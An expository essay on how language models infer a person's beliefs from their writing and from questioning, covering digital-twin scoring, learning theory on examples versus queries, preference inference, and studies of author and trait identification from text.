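# Learning a person's beliefs from their writing and by questioning them

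## The two methods and how they are scored

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can infer a person's beliefs from two sources, the person's writing and their answers to questions. Researchers test these inferences by asking the model about things the sources do not cover and comparing its answers with the person's own.

Suppose a newspaper columnist has written forty columns in favour of a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that burning a fuel releases. None of them mentions a ban on new home gas boilers, and a model has to predict what the columnist thinks of such a ban. The columns could support either answer, depending on why the columnist likes the tax. A columnist who likes it because it leaves households free to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest would find a ban clumsy, but one who wants emissions to fall fast,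 and backed the tax because it happened to be the measure on offer, would welcome a ban. Someone who had read all forty columns might still be unsure which reason applies, because columnists tend to use whichever argument suits that week's column. Asking the columnist one question over the phone might well settle it.

This matters in practice to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want. If the columnist asks an AI assistant to draft a reply to a government consultation on heating, the assistant has to take a position on the boiler ban, and it may take the wrong one because it doesn't know the columnist's view. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes such failures as principal-agent problems, the economist's term for what goes wrong when one party acts for another, which can happen because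 their aims conflict or because one knows things the other does not. Instructions rarely prevent these failures. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), an AI agent's goals are generalizations from its training data, its rewards, the provider's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, and they "are not a copy of the user's goals or plans". The assistant therefore uses other sources to fill in whatever the columnist leaves unsaid. A system that learns its values from people has the same problem, since it can only learn from the account of their views that it has.

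### The written record, elicitation and the cases between

The written record is what a person wrote for their own purposes, such as books, columns, posts, papers and messages. Elicitation means learning what a person thinks by asking them questions and recording the answers. It can be a fixed questionnaire or a long conversation, and it is called adaptive questioning when each question depends on the answers so far.

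Two things separate the written record from an interview: who chose the topics, and whether anybody could follow up. The columnist chose to write about taxes and not about boilers, and no reader could interrupt to ask why. An interviewer can do both. A good deal of real material has one feature without the other:

- In a published interview, a journalist chose the topics and could press for more, but for the benefit of readers. The model's builder finds the text ready-made and cannot add a question.
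- Written answers to set questions, such as a candidate's replies to a campaign group, cover topics that somebody else picked. The writer has time to compose them, and nobody probes a vague reply.
- In a self-description written on request, a researcher starts the process but the person decides what goes in. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked their participants for a brief paragraph of this sort, covering background, personality and demographic details.

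Park and colleagues also ran two-hour spoken interviews in which an AI interviewer worked through a fixed script and improvised follow-up questions, so a single session can mix set questions with adaptive ones.

A digital twin is a language model that answers as one particular real person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reserves the term for models of individuals and distinguishes them from cruder group personas, in which a model is given a few demographic facts and answers for everyone who fits them. Researchers can combine the answers of many twins to get a group's opinion, but they can't recover its members' individual opinions from a group persona. For example, a persona of "university-educated journalist, aged 52" would give the same verdict on boilers for every journalist who fits that description.

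### How a model uses the material

The simplest way is to put the material in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The prompt contains the forty columns, then an instruction to answer as their author would, then the question about boilers. Builders can choose what form the material takes. Kinzinger and Hartmann, for example, compare a prompt that holds a person's past answers as raw question-and-answer pairs with one that holds a condensed summary of them. Models use long prompts imperfectly, and what they pick up depends partly on where it appears in the prompt. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had to design around this problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*.

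Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen material, which changes the model's internal parameters. A model fine-tuned on the columnist's own prose would reproduce the columnist's habits without needing the columns in its prompt. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. They then tested it on new people, giving it those people's own interviews and survey answers. Such a model learns how people's accounts of themselves tend to relate to their survey answers. A prompted model lacks this training, so Park and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as a benchmark for what the data can support.

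Without the columns, the model will still give a plausible answer to the boiler question. It was trained on what enormous numbers of people say about heating, climate and government bans, so it can estimate fairly well what a typical person thinks, and better what a typical supporter of carbon taxes thinks. These estimates are its prior, the probabilities it assigns to a person's possible views before it receives a given answer. Di Cursi and colleagues use the word a little more loosely, to cover both how people in general tend to respond and the model's default answers when it has no information about the individual.

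This makes a correct answer weak evidence on its own. If most carbon-tax supporters back the ban and the columnist does too, the model may have been right without using anything specific to the columnist. Researchers can check for this by asking again with the personal material removed. Di Cursi and colleagues run their models with no text from the person, and Kinzinger and Hartmann replace the person's data with an empty block. Only the improvement over that blank run can count as learning from the material. For the columnist, some of that improvement would come just from knowing that they support a carbon tax, which a single sentence could have supplied.

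### What there is to learn

Whether there is a definite fact about what the columnist thinks of the ban, as the discussion so far has implied, depends on what a belief is. Philosophers and survey researchers disagree about that in ways that change what a model should aim at.

On the most familiar account, to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, ready to be called up when relevant. Schwitzgebel rejects this account, but in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) he describes it as probably the dominant one in recent academic philosophy. The boiler ban is a problem for this account because the columnist may never have considered it. The usual solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, is to add implicit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the stored ones. Everyone who knows that there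 are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than eleven, without storing each of these separately. In this sense, a columnist who firmly holds that government should price emissions and otherwise leave households alone already opposes the ban. If the columnist would need an afternoon of thought to reach a verdict, they have no belief yet, and a model should output "no view". There is no sharp line between the two cases, because how quickly a person can derive a belief is a matter of degree.

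On Schwitzgebel's own account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. A believer tends to say yes when asked, but also to act on the belief, draw conclusions from it and be surprised if it proves false. A person can fit this pattern to a degree, much as people are more or less extraverted, and Schwitzgebel calls the poorly fitting cases "in-between". If the columnist denounced the ban in print but felt relieved when it passed, Schwitzgebel would not count the columnist as simply against it, whatever they said in an interview. Critics reply that a list of dispositions only describes behaviour, and that stored representations explain it. Columns and interviews are both made of words, so on the dispositional account a model could predict every word correctly and still miss part of the belief.

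A third possibility is that the columnist forms the opinion when the question arrives. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes that people hold many "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other, and that most people have some on both sides. A question brings a sample of these to mind, weighted towards whatever the questionnaire or the news has just made prominent, and people answer from that sample. A question about boilers would bring different reasons to the columnist's mind if it came straight after one on poor pensioners' heating bills than if it came after one on climate targets. The theory draws on experiments in which changes to the wording and order of questions shift people's answers.

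Steady answers don't refute this. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, points out that a person who draws on similar information on two occasions will reach similar judgements, even if only the information was stored in between. For the same reason, Schwarz doubts that any critical experiment could settle whether people "have" attitudes or construct them, and thinks the choice depends on which theory is simpler and more fruitful.

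A builder must choose a target for the model, even without choosing a theory. If opinions are stored, the target is one answer per question, with "no view" among the options. If they are dispositions, it is a pattern of speech and conduct that can hold more or less strongly. If people make them up when asked, the best a model can do is give a probability for each possible answer, given the wording and the setting. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) argues for this last kind of target when a model has to stand in for someone over a long period. The model should match the range of responses the person might give in a situation, because the person would not respond identically twice. The common practice of marking a model right or wrong against one recorded answer best suits the stored-opinion account.

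### Scoring

The basic test uses held-out questions, which the person has answered but whose answers the researchers keep from the model. The columnist fills in a survey that includes a question about the boiler ban, the model predicts each reply, and the researchers count the matches. This only works if the model hasn't been given the answer elsewhere. If an interview in the prompt already asked about outlawing gas heating, the model can score well by copying the reply. To guard against this, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey item with an interview question for near-duplicate wording, first with a language model and then by hand, and dropped 27 items.

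A percentage of matches is hard to interpret without a baseline. The modal baseline is the score from predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone. If 70% of a sample support the boiler ban, predicting "support" every time is right 70% of the time without any information about individuals. The demographic baseline is the score of a model given only facts such as age, sex, education and party. A model's gain over this baseline measures how much the columns or the interview add to knowing which groups the columnist belongs to.

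The usual upper comparison for a model's score is retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again, generally two weeks later. Some studies divide the model's score by retest agreement, but this ratio can make the model look better than it is. Suppose the modal baseline is 60%, the model scores 70% and retest agreement is 80%. The model has covered only half the distance from the baseline to retest agreement, but its ratio is 70/80, or 0.875, which sounds close to perfect. The baseline's own ratio is 0.75.

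Retest agreement isn't quite a ceiling either, although Brunet treats a person's self-consistency as one. If the columnist has an 80% chance of opposing the ban each time they are asked, independently of their other answers, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "oppose" is right 80% of the time, more than 68%, because its prediction doesn't vary. A score above the retest figure therefore needn't mean that something has gone wrong.

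Many survey answers are on a scale, so a near miss deserves some credit. Kinzinger and Hartmann give a prediction of 6 a score of 0.833 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale, because it misses by one step out of a possible six. This scoring favors cautious predictions, since a model that answers 4 for everybody can never score below 0.5. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore also measure whether the model ranks people correctly on each question and whether its answers vary as widely as real ones. Di Cursi and colleagues handle the same problem by reporting errors separately for people with low, middling and high scores, since a model that always predicts close to the average will do well on the people in the middle.

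We can't compute a correlation across people for a single columnist, but we can compute one across questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the two. The correlation across questions measures whether the model agrees most strongly with the statements that the person agrees with most strongly. Nearly everyone rates honesty above cruelty, so a model that captured only shared views like this would score well for almost any person. Models can also state probabilities instead of picking one answer. The Brier score, which Park and colleagues apply for 200 of their participants, then penalises the squared gap between those probabilities and the person's answer. It comes closer to Brunet's target, but with one recorded answer per question it can't show how much the person's answers would vary.

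None of these measures gives a model credit for sounding like the person. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, has separate categories for characteristic wording and for tone. In one of its examples, a user's earlier post and later reply share the same exclamation, roughly "OMG". A model that reproduced it would have picked up a real habit of that user without learning any opinion. Similarly, a model could write a column on boilers with the columnist's dry jokes and fondness for semicolons, but in support of a ban the columnist can't stand. Another could correctly answer "opposes it, because it takes the choice away from households" in prose that nobody would mistake for the columnist's. Multiple-choice questions leave style out of the score. Open-ended replies need a judge, human or machine, who marks the position taken and ignores the voice.

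## What learning theory says about examples and questions

Learning theory studies what a learner can work out from a given kind of data, and how much data and computation it needs. Its classic results on examples and questions concern formal languages, which are very different from opinions about boilers. But they help explain why one phone call might settle a question that forty columns leave open. Related work on inferring preferences identifies a problem that more questions won't solve.

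### Learning from examples alone

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold worked out under what conditions a learner can identify an unknown language. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows which class of languages the unknown one comes from, receives one piece of data at a time, and guesses a language after each. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

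Gold compared two ways of presenting data about a language. A "text" lists the strings that belong to the language, in any order, with each appearing at least once. An "informant" lists every possible string and marks whether it belongs. With an informant, a learner can identify any context-sensitive language, which is a very broad class. A learner given only a text can't identify every regular language, even though regular languages are among the simplest patterns that computer scientists study.

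The proof for texts needs only a class that contains every finite set and one infinite set. In this example, carbon tax rates of £1 a tonne, £2 a tonne and so on without end replace the strings, and the columnist supports either some finite set of rates or all of them. The reader sees only endorsements. At first the columnist endorses £1 repeatedly. The reader must eventually guess "only £1", because the columns would look the same if that were the truth. The columnist then starts to endorse £2 as well, repeats both rates until the reader guesses "only £1 and £2", then adds £3, and so on. If this goes on forever, the columnist endorses every rate, so the columns are a proper text for the infinite set, but the reader never settles on a guess. Any reader who can identify all the finite sets therefore fails on the infinite one.

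A bolder reader who guesses "every rate" has the opposite problem. An endorsement will eventually contradict a guess that is too narrow, but if the columnist in fact stops at £50, no endorsement will ever contradict "every rate". Denials solve this problem. Given an informant, the reader can put all the candidate sets in a fixed order and always guess the first one that fits everything so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the truth about some rate, and the informant eventually covers that rate, so after finitely many eliminations the right candidate is the first one left.

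Many people have drawn large conclusions from this theorem. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument that if nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, something else must stop them from settling on too permissive a language, and that the most plausible candidate is an innate ability specific to language. Johnson notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. The mathematics requires only that something besides the examples narrows the options, and doesn't specify where it comes from. When a language model reads columns, its prior narrows the options by making support for £1 million a tonne very unlikely from the start. But a limit that comes from the prior reflects other people's views, and the columnist's limit may be different.

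### Choosing what to ask

Gold's learner takes the data as it comes, but Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, studied learners that choose their own questions. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* credits her with L*, an algorithm published in 1987 that can infer any regular language. A regular language is one that can be recognised by a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads a string one letter at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. A machine that recognises strings with an even number of a's, for example, needs only two states.

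The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define the two kinds of question that Angluin's L* algorithm uses. In a membership query, the learner picks a string and a teacher replies whether it is in the language being learned. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms that the automaton is correct or supplies a counterexample, a string that it gets wrong.

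The learner keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings. It fills each cell with a membership query, which asks whether the beginning followed by the ending is in the language. If two beginnings give the same answers for every ending tried so far, the learner treats them as leading to the same state. Once the table is complete enough to describe an automaton, the learner proposes that automaton. A counterexample shows that the learner has treated two beginnings as equivalent when they behave differently, so it separates them and continues. Every counterexample adds at least one state. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, the learner needs at most n proposals, and the total number of questions grows only polynomially with n and the length of the counterexamples.

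Neither kind of question alone lets a learner identify a regular language both with certainty and in polynomial time. Infinitely many regular languages fit any finite list of membership answers, so a learner with only those answers can never be certain which language is correct. A learner with only equivalence queries could eventually find a correct automaton by proposing every automaton in turn, but *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no learner limited to these queries can learn the regular languages in polynomial time.

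Learning from passive examples is much harder. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, considered a learner that receives random strings, each correctly marked as in or out. This learner gets negative examples, which Gold's text lacks. Even so, an efficient method for learning automata from such examples would break well-known public-key cryptosystems. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt messages and so produce unlimited pairs of plain and coded messages. A learner that could infer from those pairs a rule for reading new coded messages would have broken the code. A compact rule exists, since the holder of the private key uses it, but if the system is secure, nobody can extract it from the examples in a feasible amount of time.

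Random checks can replace the teacher that L* relies on to check a complete hypothesis. This matters because no real person could read a full model of their own opinions and point to an error in it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with random sampling. If a hypothesis is wrong about at least 5% of cases, the chance that it passes 90 random checks is at most 0.95 to the power 90, which is just under 1%. Held-out questions can check a digital twin in the same way. A learner with membership queries and random examples can thus learn an automaton to any desired accuracy, while one with only random examples cannot, because it can't choose which cases to ask about.

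Angluin also describes questions about whole sets of cases, which are closer to what a good interviewer asks. In a disjointness query, the learner asks whether a given set has any member in common with the unknown one. An interviewer could ask the columnist, "Is there any ban you would support?" An answer of "no" covers boilers, petrol cars and everything else at once. A reply like "well, leaded petrol" is a counterexample that the interviewer might never have thought to try. The theory assumes a teacher who answers such questions correctly, but a columnist who says "no" may have forgotten about leaded petrol.

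Being able to ask questions doesn't always help a learner. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that no efficient learner with membership queries can predict Boolean formulas in general, or unions of several automata, assuming that standard problems such as inverting RSA encryption are intractable. So a learner can find one automaton by asking about cases, but may fail when the answer depends on several automata combined. The proof builds on a form of encryption that stays secure even if an attacker can have messages of their choice decrypted.

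These hardness results are about the worst case, and people don't design their opinions to resist inference, so the columnist's views may not be hard for a model to learn. But the results do imply that a reader may be unable to recover the rule behind someone's views from examples, even if that rule is short and consistent.

### A threshold for risk

As a simpler case, suppose a patient will accept an operation whenever its risk of a serious complication is at or below some limit between 0% and 100%, and a model has to find this limit to within one percentage point. Say the limit is 37%.

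If the model can ask questions, it should always ask about the midpoint of the remaining range. The patient refuses 50%, accepts 25%, refuses 37.5%, then accepts 31.3%, 34.4%, 35.9% and 36.7%. After these seven answers, the limit is between 36.7% and 37.5%. Seven halvings cut any 100-point range to 100/128 of a point, or about 0.78. Each answer gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

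Now suppose the model can't choose its questions and can only read a record of the patient's decisions about risks scattered at random between 0% and 100%. After about 100 decisions, the highest accepted risk will be about one point below the limit on average. The gap between the highest accepted risk and the lowest refused one averages one point after about 200 decisions, but the model would need about 475 to be 95% sure of a gap that small. A random decision only helps if it falls inside the remaining gap, and fewer do as the gap shrinks. The advantage of asking therefore grows with the precision required. Narrowing the gap to a tenth of a point takes ten questions or roughly 2,000 random decisions.

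A record of accepted risks alone is even worse. If the patient accepted risks of 5%, 12%, 20% and 31%, their limit could be anywhere from 31% to 100%. Further acceptances can raise the lower bound but never reduce the upper one, which is a simple case of Gold's problem with learning from texts.

To narrow down the patient's limit, we have to assume something about how these four cases got into the record. Suppose doctors offered risks at random across the whole range and the record kept those that the patient accepted. The probability that all four cases would be at or below 31% is then (31/37)⁴, or 49%, if the limit is 37%, but only 1.4% if the limit is 90%. The usual estimate for n cases multiplies the highest accepted value by (n + 1)/n, which here gives 31 × 5/4, or about 39%. That is close to 37%, but it depends entirely on the assumption. If the patient's doctor never offers anything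 riskier than 32%, a patient with a limit of 90% could leave the same record. A columnist's archive has the same problem, because readers usually don't know how the columnist chose the topics.

The analogy with people is loose, and some of the differences make questions less useful. People sometimes answer wrongly, and bisection copes badly with errors. If the patient wrongly says "yes" to 50%, every later question falls in the wrong half of the range. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%. The patient may also have no fixed limit. They might accept 40% to walk again but only 2% to lose a scar, and if Zaller and Feldman are right about how people answer surveys, the figure will also depend on what the conversation has just brought to mind.

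A person's writing contains more than a list of what they accept. People write denials, and "I would never back a tax above £100" rules out every rate above £100, as Gold's informant would. They also give reasons. A patient who writes "I won't risk being unable to lift my granddaughter" has told the reader something about knees, backs and shoulders without mentioning any figure. So Gold's theorem doesn't show that a model can't learn someone's views from their writing. A difficulty remains, though, because the writer decides which denials and reasons to include, and may include none about the boiler ban.

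### Separating preferences from mistakes

So far the learner has only had to predict what a person would accept. An assistant that acts for someone also needs to know which of their choices reflect what they want and which are mistakes. Suppose the patient turns down a 10% risk the day after hearing about a neighbour's botched operation. The assistant's advice will depend on whether it respects this refusal or treats it as an overreaction to a vivid story.

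Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's good reasoning, biases and limitations. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They then assume that the observer knows π perfectly and only has to split it into p and R.

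Without further assumptions, this is hopeless. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π anyway, so no observation can rule any reward out. The natural remedy is Occam's razor: among the explanations that fit, prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and then construct some absurd explanations that do very well on this measure:

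- The patient wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner just carries out π.
- The patient wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for whatever action π specifies and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The patient hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for whatever action π specifies and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

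Each of these needs only a few lines of code on top of π itself. Any explanation that reproduces the patient's behaviour must contain enough information to generate π, so no explanation can be much shorter than these. A sensible explanation, such as "wants to be out of pain, but overreacts to vivid stories", has to specify much more, including how strong the overreaction is and which stories trigger it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of what counts as irrational differ between cultures and even change within one person over time, which suggests that the sensible split contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

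This last part of the case is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a sensible explanation can be very complicated too and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The argument may also imply things that few people accept, such as that simplicity is useless in physics. Physicists explain events by laws plus starting conditions, but one could equally well propose an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that happens.

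A further result holds even if that objection succeeds. Reversing the sign of both parts of any sensible explanation gives a person with the opposite desires and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The reversed explanation predicts identical behaviour and needs only a trivial amount of extra code. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a patient who wants to be well and reasons tolerably from one who wants to be ill and reasons perversely. A wrong choice could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an agent does without knowing the true reward function, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

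A model can still predict people despite all this, and the observer in the theorem already does so perfectly. Armstrong makes the same distinction in the essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*: we can attribute beliefs and desires to someone to predict them, or to find out what they want so that we can help them get it, and success at prediction doesn't bring success at helping. A digital twin could pass every held-out test while the assistant built on it still mistakes the patient's fears for wishes, or wishes for fears.

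### Whether asking gets round this

Questioning the patient would not let the observer choose, because answers are behaviour, and π already includes the patient's answer to every possible question. The theorem holds even for an observer who knows all those answers in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show that the same action can fit different beliefs and desires. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If we asked her, she might well say "I wanted the money" in either case. We could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann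 reply that we already rely on many assumptions about people when we interpret their conduct. Looking inside her head would help only if we knew what we found there represented.

Armstrong takes up the suggestion in the essay *Normative assumptions*. People lie, leave things out and misjudge themselves, so their statements about their own values aren't reliable as they stand. One could train a system on examples of lies and half-truths, but somebody has to label those examples, and the labels are also human statements, with the same weaknesses.

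Yet people routinely judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One is that when someone says "I shouldn't have done that", the regret is usually accurate. Another concerns which influences on a choice ought to matter. Armstrong imagines a buyer who offers more for something after hearing a high random number, which almost everyone would call a bias. Opinions are less clear if the buyer offers more because the seller was complimentary and less because the seller was insulting. If the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world, paying more after a compliment looks rational. The price could change by the same amount in each case, but we classify the change differently because we think public humiliation bears on what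 people care about and random numbers don't.

The theorem still applies to questions, but they become very useful if we assume, for example, that people are usually right about their own mistakes. The assistant can then ask the patient, "Would you have said no if you hadn't heard about your neighbour?" A record of refusals can't separate the two explanations, and a diary could only do so if the patient had happened to write about the neighbour. The answer's usefulness depends on how far the assumption holds, which varies between people and topics.

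### Two proposals for extending a person's answers

Alignment researchers have tried to define what a person wants by how that person would answer questions nobody has asked them yet. Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the fact that very few of a person's preferences are active at any moment. Someone writing an essay isn't thinking about their taste in music, but a question would bring it to mind. A "hypothetical" is a short intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes the person imagine a situation and judge it. Armstrong considers all the hypotheticals that could reach a person over a short period, perhaps a week, and the judgement each would produce if it were the first one the person encountered. An AI could never put them all to a person, so it would have to estimate the judgements.

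One-step hypotheticals raise an issue that is new to the person. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a tribe of them. The aim is to learn what the person would think on first meeting the problem, not what a wiser or better-informed version of them would think. A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expects the replies to contradict each other more than replies to familiar questions do, but in informative patterns.

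Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, applies this to someone pricing a toy-sized violin. Across many imagined askings, the prices average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the description includes the word "handmade". In reality, Armstrong thinks, one could ask only once or perhaps twice before the questions changed the person's attitude to the violin. If that is right, the bisection method's seven questions are too many. Armstrong proposes learning the general pattern, such as a weakness for handmade things, from how the person values other objects, and then using it to interpret the one or two answers about the violin. A commenter, tailcalled, objected that the later answers might be better, since we usually think that opinions improve with reflection.

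Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sides with reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an early attempt to define a precise goal for an AI along these lines, though he said it didn't adequately solve the problem of controlling one. His essay *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a version that works from recorded answers. It assumes a very powerful prediction algorithm and a log of questions, each followed by the person's answer. To answer a new question, the machine adds it to the log and predicts what comes next. In 99% of cases it simply uses that prediction. In the other 1% it also runs a training step, in which the person spends a few days answering a question properly and the result is added to the log.

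During those days the person can ask the machine any related question, and it predicts their considered answer. Someone who wants to know how long a flight will take can ask about the weather and the crew, and the answers to those questions can depend on further questions. Christiano defines the person's considered judgement as the answer that this process no longer changes, meaning that a few days' thought with the machine's help leads to the same answer the machine already predicts.

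Christiano identifies a serious flaw in the scheme as first stated. If the training questions are random strings, nearly all of them are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. He fixes this by drawing the training questions from the same distribution as the questions the machine actually has to answer. A real predictor, such as a digital twin that scores well on one set of survey questions, has the same weakness if its users then ask it about something else.

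The scheme also partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. It needs only predictions and leaves people to correct their own mistakes, so it never has to separate a person's wants from their errors. But it still requires a normative assumption, that what someone would conclude after days of well-assisted thought is what should count. Christiano worries that a four-year-old's considered judgement on political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that an adult's might look just as poor to somebody wiser. He replies that adults, unlike four-year-olds, know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and that this may be enough for their thinking to keep improving.

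## Models built from what a person has written

The hardness results don't rule out models learning a great deal from ordinary prose, and experiments can show how much they do learn. Researchers have tested whether a model can work out who wrote a text, what sort of person the author is, and what the author knows or thinks about matters the text doesn't mention. These abilities are separate, so a model might recognise the columnist from one unsigned paragraph about parking fines but wrongly predict their view on boilers, or predict that view correctly without being able to name them.

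### Identity

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing, so a right answer had to come from what they had learned in training. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had access to them as a former programme co-chair and ran this test alone. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It gave the right username for 31% of new Reddit comments.

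Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 2% of comments by Reddit users who had been inactive in that forum over the previous year, 13% for users with up to 50 posts there, and 69% for users with more than 500. Desai and colleagues also gave the model only each ICML reviewer's name and asked it to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar it was with that person. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

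The models also explained their answers, citing opinions as well as habits of style. For one review in a Nature journal, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's British spelling, self-description as mainly a wellbeing researcher, and specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier in the long run. Across the ICML reviews, explanations that cited technical reasoning or earlier research tended to go with correct answers, while those about layout and form tended to go with wrong ones.

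So a model can use an opinion in the text to identify a person known to hold it. Desai and colleagues didn't test whether a model can also predict opinions that aren't in the text. Identifying a well-known author could be a shortcut to doing that, because the model could then use whatever else it learned about the author in training. This shortcut wouldn't work for an author who wasn't in its training data.

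### Traits

In *Language Models Model Us* (2024), researchers in an AI safety training programme gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. They asked it to guess five facts about each writer and scored the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The baseline sets its probabilities only from how common each answer is in the sample.

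| Trait | Model correct | Baseline correct | Model's Brier score | Baseline Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Education | 79% | 56% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 66% | 53% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% | 0.42 | 0.29 |

For age, the model was right more often than the baseline but had a worse Brier score, because it was overconfident and the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to fit how often it was actually right, its score improved to 0.31 for age and 0.18 for sexuality, both better than the baseline. So the profiles did contain information about these traits, but the model's original probabilities misstated how strong that information was. Even after rescaling, the model's best guess about sexuality was right less often than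 guessing "straight" every time.

The researchers chose these traits because they could find datasets that paired them with free writing. They say that an author's beliefs, personality and credulity matter much more but are harder to measure. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, went a little further and asked models to infer the occupations and interests of 383 Twitter users from 50 tweets each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right occupational group for 78% of the users when there were 18 groups, but for only 62% when there were 38 narrower ones.

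Personality is closer to belief, and here the results depend a lot on the test. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) represent each person by a list of 128 numbers, which a small added network converts into an invisible prefix to the model's prompt. They leave the model's own parameters unchanged and adjust the numbers until the model assigns a high probability to the posts the person wrote. They also require a person's own numbers to predict their posts better than somebody else's do, because otherwise the system could settle on one prefix that suits everybody moderately well. The training never uses personality labels.

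Cho and Cheong then had the model answer interview questions as each of 360 new people. One question was about the first ten minutes at a party where they know only one person. A separate program, trained on real people's posts, estimated a personality from the answers. For the Myers-Briggs types, which sort people into either-or categories such as introvert and extravert, the area under the curve was 0.782. This is the chance that the program scores a random person from one category above a random person from the other, so guessing gets 0.5. When the model received another person's numbers, the area was 0.468.

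No method did well on the Big Five, a set of graded traits with better support among psychologists than the Myers-Briggs types. The area under the curve was at or near 0.6 in one dataset, and the correlations were below 0.21 in the other. The Myers-Briggs labels came from people who display their type on a forum and who may also write about it. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that their scoring program may respond partly to topic or vocabulary. If so, the model could score well by using a person's favourite words, even if it reproduced nothing about their character.

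### Knowledge and opinions

In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what people know. They collected the Google search histories of 316 German-speaking adults and downloaded the pages those people had visited, an average of 3.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per person. These pages show what people read rather than what they wrote. For each of 36 multiple-choice questions, a small model received the five most relevant passages from a person's pages and predicted which of four options that person had picked.

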